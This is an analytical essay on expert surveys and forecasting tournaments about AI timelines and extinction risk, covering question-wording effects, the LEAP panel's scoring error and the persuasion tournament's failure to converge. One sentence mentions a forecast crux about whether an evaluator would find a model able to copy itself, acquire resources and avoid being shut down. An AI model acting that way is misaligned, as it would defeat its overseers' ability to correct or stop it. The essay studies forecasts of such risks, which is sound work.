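The Expert Survey randomly assigned experts to different versions of its questions, which makes it a source of proper experiments on wording. The largest of these experiments concerns dates. A person's beliefs about when an event will happen form a probability curve that rises over time, and researchers can ask for points on it in two ways. They can name a year and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by then (fixed years), or name a probability and ask for the year (fixed probabilities). Someone who gives an event a 50% chance within 20 years should give the same pair of numbers either way.

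In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probabilities group's answers implied a 50% chance of reaching it within 17 years, while the fixed-years group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same pattern. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round, describes framing effects in all its prediction questions and in the pilot studies.

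The team fits a curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the curves across both groups, which in 2023 gave a date of 2047, 24 years ahead. No single question produced that date, and a different split of respondents between the two versions would have changed it. The 17-year gap between the versions is larger than the change that attracted most attention, a 13-year fall in the combined forecast since the 2022 survey. That fall is still good evidence that opinion moved, because it also appears when the researchers compare only people who answered the fixed-probability version, and because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was sooner than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years. Wording can strongly affect the date without affecting the change between two surveys, provided both surveys use the same wording.

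The gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations is even larger. The team also asked when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
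| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. The two forecasts are much closer at lower probabilities. In 2023, the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

The two questions differed in more than the one word to which the gap is sometimes attributed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who received the question about occupations had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they may well have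 given a later date for all occupations. Grace and her co-authors say they do not know what accounts for the gap. They could test whether the earlier questions contribute to it by asking a random group about all occupations without those questions.

The wording of the extinction questions made much less difference. The general version specified no deadline or mechanism, another asked about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third asked about the next 100 years.

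| Version | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second version should not receive a higher probability than the first, but its median is twice as high. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more probable than a general one that includes it. The evidence for it here is weak, though. Respondents favoured round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. The underlying difference is four percentage points, about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, from about 150 people each. The six-point drop in the version with a deadline is about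 2.5 standard errors and is in the logically required direction.

Wording does not always matter. When the team added an example about biased AI systems to a question on how much society should prioritise safety research, the answers did not change. Grace cites the similar medians on extinction as a sign that the result is robust, and it is robust to these changes of wording. But every version of the extinction question asked for a percentage, so we can't tell whether experts would give the same answer in odds.

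### A share of a panel is not a probability

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match a rapid scenario, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented the figure in much the same way.

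The institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each label as the best match for the general level of progress. Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in November, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and compared it to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't tell you the candidate's chance of winning, which might be 80%. By 2 December the institute had corrected the sentence, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

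titotal, who took the criticism to the institute, set out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. It is easiest to begin with an intermediate question, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The panel can choose "rapid" because progress really was rapid, or choose it by mistake. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it did not. The answer should then be

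0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361, or about 36%.

The same calculation can run backwards, from an answer to the belief behind it:

| Panel chooses "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel chooses "rapid" if it is not | Answer from someone who believes 23% | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 3% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 4% |

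titotal writes that the answer equals the belief only if the panel is certain to be right. The second row is a counterexample, since the two kinds of error can also cancel out. But nothing in the survey shows whether they do, and on the assumptions in the last row a reported 23% would come from someone who gave rapid progress a chance of only 4%.

LEAP asked about a share of the panel, so the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. titotal imagines a panel of 57 in which 49 people would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would choose it if not. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, that is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or 21.3 people, which is 37% of the panel. (The post gives 20 people and 35%, which would fit counts of about 51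 and 11.) If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 13 people. That is also 23% of the panel, but only by coincidence, since the best answer would still be 13 if the person gave rapid progress a 5% or 45% chance.

The institute asked about the panel's opinions because those can be scored in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. The method works well for a clear-cut event. If volcanologists in 2050 will all agree on whether a volcano has erupted, someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance does best under squared error by answering that 51% of them will say it has, because the expected share equals the probability. Bouchard raised this case as a puzzle, since the actual share will be either 0% or 100% and an answer in between seems odd. The expected share and the probability differ when the panel may be split or mistaken,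 which is likely with labels as loose as "slow" and "rapid".

In the exchange that titotal reports, Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that asking people to predict other experts' answers separates a stubborn person's own view from a useful forecast. If Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of his colleagues' answers is still informative. titotal replies that a single number can't separate the two. An answer of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. Karger is more convincing when he says that the error had no large effect on the report as a whole, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. The question was one of 18, though it was among the few about AI progress in general.

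The corrected sentence describes the question accurately but may not match what the panellists meant by their answers. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages and did not end with a reminder of what the panellists were to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question. If most of the panel also misread it and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original sentence is closer to what they believed than the corrected one. Readers cannot tell from the answers alone how many panellists made this mistake.

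Bouchard also objected that putting the slow scenario at the bottom of the scale may lead people to treat it as the least that could happen. Even in that scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots make coffee in some homes. The correction does not address this objection. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both sides accept that framing could matter, but measuring its effect would require more than one version of the question. The author said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and that the institute would publish more about them.

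### What a wording audit should require

An auditor needs to see everything the respondent saw, including the examples, the preceding questions, the form of the answer box and the scoring rule. To an auditor who had not seen the examples and the 1-in-X box, the graduates' two answers would look like a change of mind. The published summary should also name the quantity respondents were asked to estimate, so that it never presents a predicted share of a panel as the chance of an event.

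The organisers should test all four combinations of format and examples, randomly assigning them to the kind of experts whose answers are reported in the news. This would take only about 400 people, 100 for each combination, or about a seventh of the number who answered Grace's 2023 survey. Even if the standard deviation of experts' answers were two orders of magnitude, a tenfold difference between two groups of 100 would be about 3.5 standard errors.

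Some respondents should also receive the same question in two forms. The Expert Survey gives each person either fixed years or fixed probabilities to avoid confusion. This is sensible for most of the sample, but it means an auditor cannot compare one person's answers to both forms. The organisers could also restate each person's answer in other terms, for instance 5% as 1 in 20 or five in every hundred, and let them revise it. If most people keep their original figure, the format probably didn't determine it.

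When a question asks what a panel will conclude, titotal suggests also asking each respondent how likely rapid progress is and what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened. If organisers also ask what share would choose "rapid" if progress were not rapid, they can calculate what each respondent's prediction about the panel should be. They could then use large gaps between the calculated predictions and the ones respondents gave to see how many had misread the question. Grace's team already has test respondents say aloud what they think a question means, which can catch some misreadings before the survey goes out.

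If different wordings still produce different answers after all this, the published result should include both answers. For the 2023 survey, that would mean reporting that AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2040 or by 2057, depending on how they were asked, and that the average of the two groups' curves gives 2047.

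## Forecasters and specialists in debate over extinction risk

People who answer a survey don't have to defend their answers to anyone who disagrees. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together for four months and paid them to argue well, but their estimates hardly moved towards each other. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, gave them moderators and video calls, and got much the same result. The two studies rule out some of the obvious explanations for the disagreement, but they don't settle who is right.

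### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to Williams, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but a table in the same post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

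Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore wanted participants' reasons as well as their forecasts, and ran the tournament in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. In the last stage, participants could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts again. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments.

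Participants could win prizes for good written explanations. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will answer.

### What the two groups predicted

The table gives median forecasts of extinction and catastrophe by 2100. Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left, and catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. In the rows on AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

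| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in percentage points, forecasters and specialists were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. When the two groups' extinction estimates are compared as ratios, the gaps for AI and nuclear weapons look much more alike. Participants with high estimates for AI also tended to have high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so part of the disagreement about AI seems to be about how easily anything could wipe out humanity.

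The sixfold gap between the two groups' medians is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. One reader of the institute's announcement calculated that, for extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval around the median was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters and three times the bottom for domain experts. Intervals that narrow can't account for the gap. They show how precisely the study estimated each group's median, not how sure the forecasters were.

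The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction through AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural events such as asteroid strikes sum to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The gap may reflect causes that nobody listed, or this may be another case in which the group medians are inconsistent even though each member's own forecasts are consistent.

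The ratio between the groups' medians was much larger for earlier dates. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the AI specialists' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. The ratio was about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100.

A survey after the tournament extended the horizon to 2200. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI specialists' was 6% and 7%. The specialists' median was six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but a little over twice theirs for 2200.

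Hadshar also concludes from these answers that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate of extinction through AI if they suppose that AGI arrives. The superforecasters who answered the later survey had given 0.225% in the tournament and gave 1% in the survey. But the later question asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause, without supposing AGI, were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The apparent rise could therefore come entirely from the change of question.

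The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The one exception was in the closing survey, where superforecasters divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on these risks and ranked AI second, behind nuclear weapons.

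### Why so few people changed their minds

The working paper *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that forecasts converged very little during the tournament. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), states that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise a probability by exactly as much as each piece of evidence warrants.

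Persistent disagreement may not be so puzzling, even for Bayesians. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% both learn something that is twice as likely to be true if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each should double their odds, which takes the superforecaster to 0.76% and the expert to 5.8%. Both have updated correctly and agree on what the evidence means, but the gap between them has grown from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Two people who start with different odds and weigh the same evidence in the same way will keep the same ratio between their odds, however much evidence they share.

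The forecasters' and specialists' views should move closer together when they learn that so many other thoughtful people disagree, because a competent judge's opinion is evidence too. A participant can discount that opinion only by thinking the other group is less competent on this question or more biased.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants sought to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-range questions, where they were less likely to be embarrassed by the result. They note that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. This is weak evidence, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet should forecast the next few years much as everyone else does. They also found that these proponents overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.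 This is stronger evidence, since the participants had spent months in discussion, but people who mix mainly with others who share their worries could easily make the same mistake. Both observations concern the participants who were worried about AI, and the superforecasters were no easier to persuade.

Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One suggested that the superforecasters and experts began to exchange views only after months of work, when many people were making less effort. This participant thought that other causes mattered more, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. One participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about a pandemic, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This person's teammates were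 a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another could not remember a comment thread ever changing anyone's beliefs, and had wanted to set up calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published two independent assessments of the working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). After the journal version came out, The Unjournal had the AI model Claude compare the paper's versions with the evaluators' suggestions. Claude concluded that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but that the journal version did not incorporate several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal cautioned that Claude or the evaluators might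 be mistaken, or that the suggested changes might not have been warranted. More statistical inference would be particularly useful for the AI estimates, because the specialists' 3% for extinction is the median of only 29 answers.

### A second attempt with 22 people

Many readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their outlook. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study the institute ran in April and May 2023 to test such explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents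 work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the researchers expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved the concerned group's experts. Because the researchers chose participants for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the two groups can't be generalised to superforecasters or specialists as a whole.

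The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on the risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with a member of the other group. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and steered the online discussion when it became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

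The forecasters and specialists estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or as a collapse that keeps either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year, in either case for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
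| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' ranges of estimates did not overlap at the start or the end of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was how policymakers and the public had responded to recent AI progress. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. Only one of the six cited the kind of point the debate was meant to focus on. That participant had gained a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

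Some of the difference came from defining an existential catastrophe as one that almost nobody survives. The sceptics gave a median probability of 1% to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, roughly ten times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, so a large disagreement remained.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

The researchers tested four explanations of the disagreement. The first was that participants had not engaged with each other enough or did not understand the other side's case. At the end of the project, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side. Both groups listed the arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the arguments that AI had progressed quickly and that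 alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is technically difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues take these lists as moderate evidence against the first explanation.

The sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument in the concerned group's own list, that survival would also need many things to go right and that many of them seem unlikely. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The omission is more important than the researchers suggest, because the missing argument is the direct answer to the sceptics' own argument about the many steps to extinction. The sceptics did include a point that the concerned group hardly mentioned, that a very dangerous possibility deserves caution even if it is unlikely.

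A stricter test would have mixed the sceptics' summaries with genuine ones and asked concerned participants to tell them apart. No such test was run, so the evidence is the researchers' own comparison of the two lists. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. Some people on both sides still thought the others had misunderstood them.

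Ezra Karger, a co-author of both studies, rejects the first explanation outright. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he asked whether the participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the subject, and answered that there was no evidence for it. (In the same interview he recalled the tournament's medians for extinction through AI as 6% and 1%, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.)

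### What could be observed by 2030

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name early events that would bring their estimates together. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes, and gave four of them roughly an hour each.

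One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For a typical pair of opponents, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, knowing the answer would be expected to narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

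Karger said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but that they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, their estimate should fall only slightly, to (0.1 − 0.01 × 1) / 0.99, or about 0.09%. The concerned group would become less worried in that case, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

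The sceptics' low starting estimates limit how important any question can look to them in advance. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The other strong cruxes mostly differed between the groups. For the concerned group, they tended to be about alignment and alignment research. Karger also named a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year, which might start a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics' main cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual milestones in AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups. Whether their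 own peers would change their minds by 2030 was a highly informative crux for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign that important new information had come out than simply conform.

The data support only the conclusion that no single question the researchers tried would close much of the gap, which is weaker than Karger's claim that the second explanation is refuted. The researchers asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how the participants would react if several came true together. The Forecasting Research Institute itself notes that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have one question that would settle the disagreement, because if they had one they would already disagree less.

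### A thousand years instead of eighty

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the longer term, but the study found surprising agreement there. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the median was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

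The two groups also differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. These arguments don't fully explain why the sceptics expected more than three centuries between very capable AI and AI displacing humans, and the institute lists the question for further research.

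For the thousand-year figures, the researchers lengthened the period from about 80 years to 1,000 and added outcomes much less severe than extinction. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took the figures to mean that the sceptics mainly think things will take longer to go wrong, and that both sides should want many of the same precautions. Timing is only part of the explanation, because the figures also cover the less severe outcomes.

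A rough calculation suggests that the length of time and the severity of the outcome both contributed to the difference between the sceptics' two estimates. If their 30% is spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% of it falls before 2100, which is lower by a factor of 11. Their estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, lower again by a factor of more than 20. If the sceptics expect a constant risk, severity therefore explains more of the difference than time does. If they expect most of the danger to come late, as their date of 2450 suggests, time explains more of it.

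The tournament's figures also suggest that timing matters, and they don't have the same problem. When one survey extended the deadline from 2100 to 2200 and changed nothing else in the question, the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell by more than half.

Many sceptics did not see themselves as dismissing the danger. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

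### Different starting points

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagree about AI because they hold different views of the world in general. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, in which less intelligent species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Karger thinks the evidence supports both this explanation and the third.

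A less flattering explanation is that the experts were worried before they became experts. The institute advertised the tournament on the forum of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a prominent cause. The notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the tournament's results suggested that specialists who give up months for an unusual project are probably more open to unorthodox ideas than those who don't. This is a guess, because nobody measured the participants' personalities.

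Selection probably raised the experts' estimates, but it can't easily account for the whole gap, because AI researchers who had not volunteered for a project on existential risk also gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters. Their median in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was 5% for the next 100 years, more than ten times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The comparison is loose because the 5% also covers severe disempowerment.

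The corresponding doubt about superforecasters is that they rely too heavily on the past. They earned their reputation on questions that were open for an average of 214 days, and expecting little change over such a short period is usually right. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. These results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters' long-range estimates because of their record.

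Some good forecasters give higher figures than the tournament's superforecasters. Hadshar cites an estimate of 1.9% for extinction through AI by 2100 from the forecasting website Metaculus, five times the superforecasters' median. A reader of the tournament's announcement noted that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety had both done well in Alexander's yearly contest and gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster.

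Some readers who commented on the adversarial collaboration thought that the two sides disagreed about the burden of proof. One pointed out that AI has never come close to destroying humanity, so a sceptic can rely on the historical record without analysing any particular scenario. Someone who expects a break with that record has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation will naturally have several steps. On this view, the concerned group's arguments are long because of the position they are defending, and not necessarily because they have a taste for theory.

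Another reader accepted this but thought it did not defend the argument, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for their length, and this one had failed to persuade people selected for their good judgement. The reader also thought the safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

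This is a serious argument, but it takes the sceptics' starting point for granted. The concerned group starts from the view that a species does badly when something more intelligent arrives, so for them survival needs the long explanation. Neither default fits the case well. The sceptics rely on a historical record from a world without highly capable AI, which even they thought had a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The concerned group relies on the example of mammals that humans hunted to extinction, but those mammals did not design humans or have any chance to test them first.

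Different starting points would explain why the participants could repeat most of each other's arguments and still not change their minds, and why forecasters in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. But the adversarial collaboration's evidence for these starting points comes mainly from what people wrote about AI. One reader objected that we can't call the concerned group's trust in long arguments a difference of worldview until we know whether they trust such arguments on other subjects too. If they make an exception for AI, their trust looks more like special pleading. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed studying whether the same difference appears in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

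## A repeated panel on AI catastrophe and AI benefit

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration each followed people for a few months, too short to show how opinions respond to events. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, LEAP, in June 2025 to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years. In two consecutive surveys in 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe and how much AI might improve health, incomes and life satisfaction.

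### Who is on the panel

At launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and panellists write down their reasons. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and for good reasons. The accuracy prizes can do little to encourage accurate forecasts about 2100, because those forecasts will be resolved long after the panel has ended.

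People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts in the institute's target group but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the target group but 8% of respondents. The institute corrects for this by weighting answers so that the sample resembles the target group, which made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three waves. But those waves covered technical progress, science and adoption. Ties to effective altruism are more likely to be associated with high estimates of catastrophe, so the institute would need to repeat the check for questions about catastrophe.

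Many of the questions ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Here the condition is that AI progress by 2030 has been slow, moderate or rapid. The same three labels caused the wording error in the panel's first report. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

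### The same people nine months later

The first question the panel answered twice is about AI's effect on society by 2040. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panellist divides 100% probability among the levels, and their expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

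The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same people, including 264 experts and superforecasters, in Wave 1 (summer 2025) and Wave 8 (April and May 2026).

| Group | Mean expected level, Wave 1 | Mean expected level, Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
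| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, mainly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts. By contrast, four months of paid argument in 2022 had produced very little convergence on extinction. The panellists may have been responding to nine months of AI progress. But the institute publishes the answers from each wave, so some of them may have moved towards the group after seeing how others answered.

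Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so most of the large changes cancelled out. Some of these changes were probably noise, since few people would divide 100% among six levels in the same way twice. The institute could measure this noise and subtract it by asking a random part of the panel the same question again after two or three weeks.

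Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. The institute's heading for this result is "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

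### Catastrophe after slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, which the tournament had defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians, shown here with the tournament's 2022 medians.

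| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The institute says the scenarios differ roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Panellists with high and low estimates agreed that the main reason for the difference is that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

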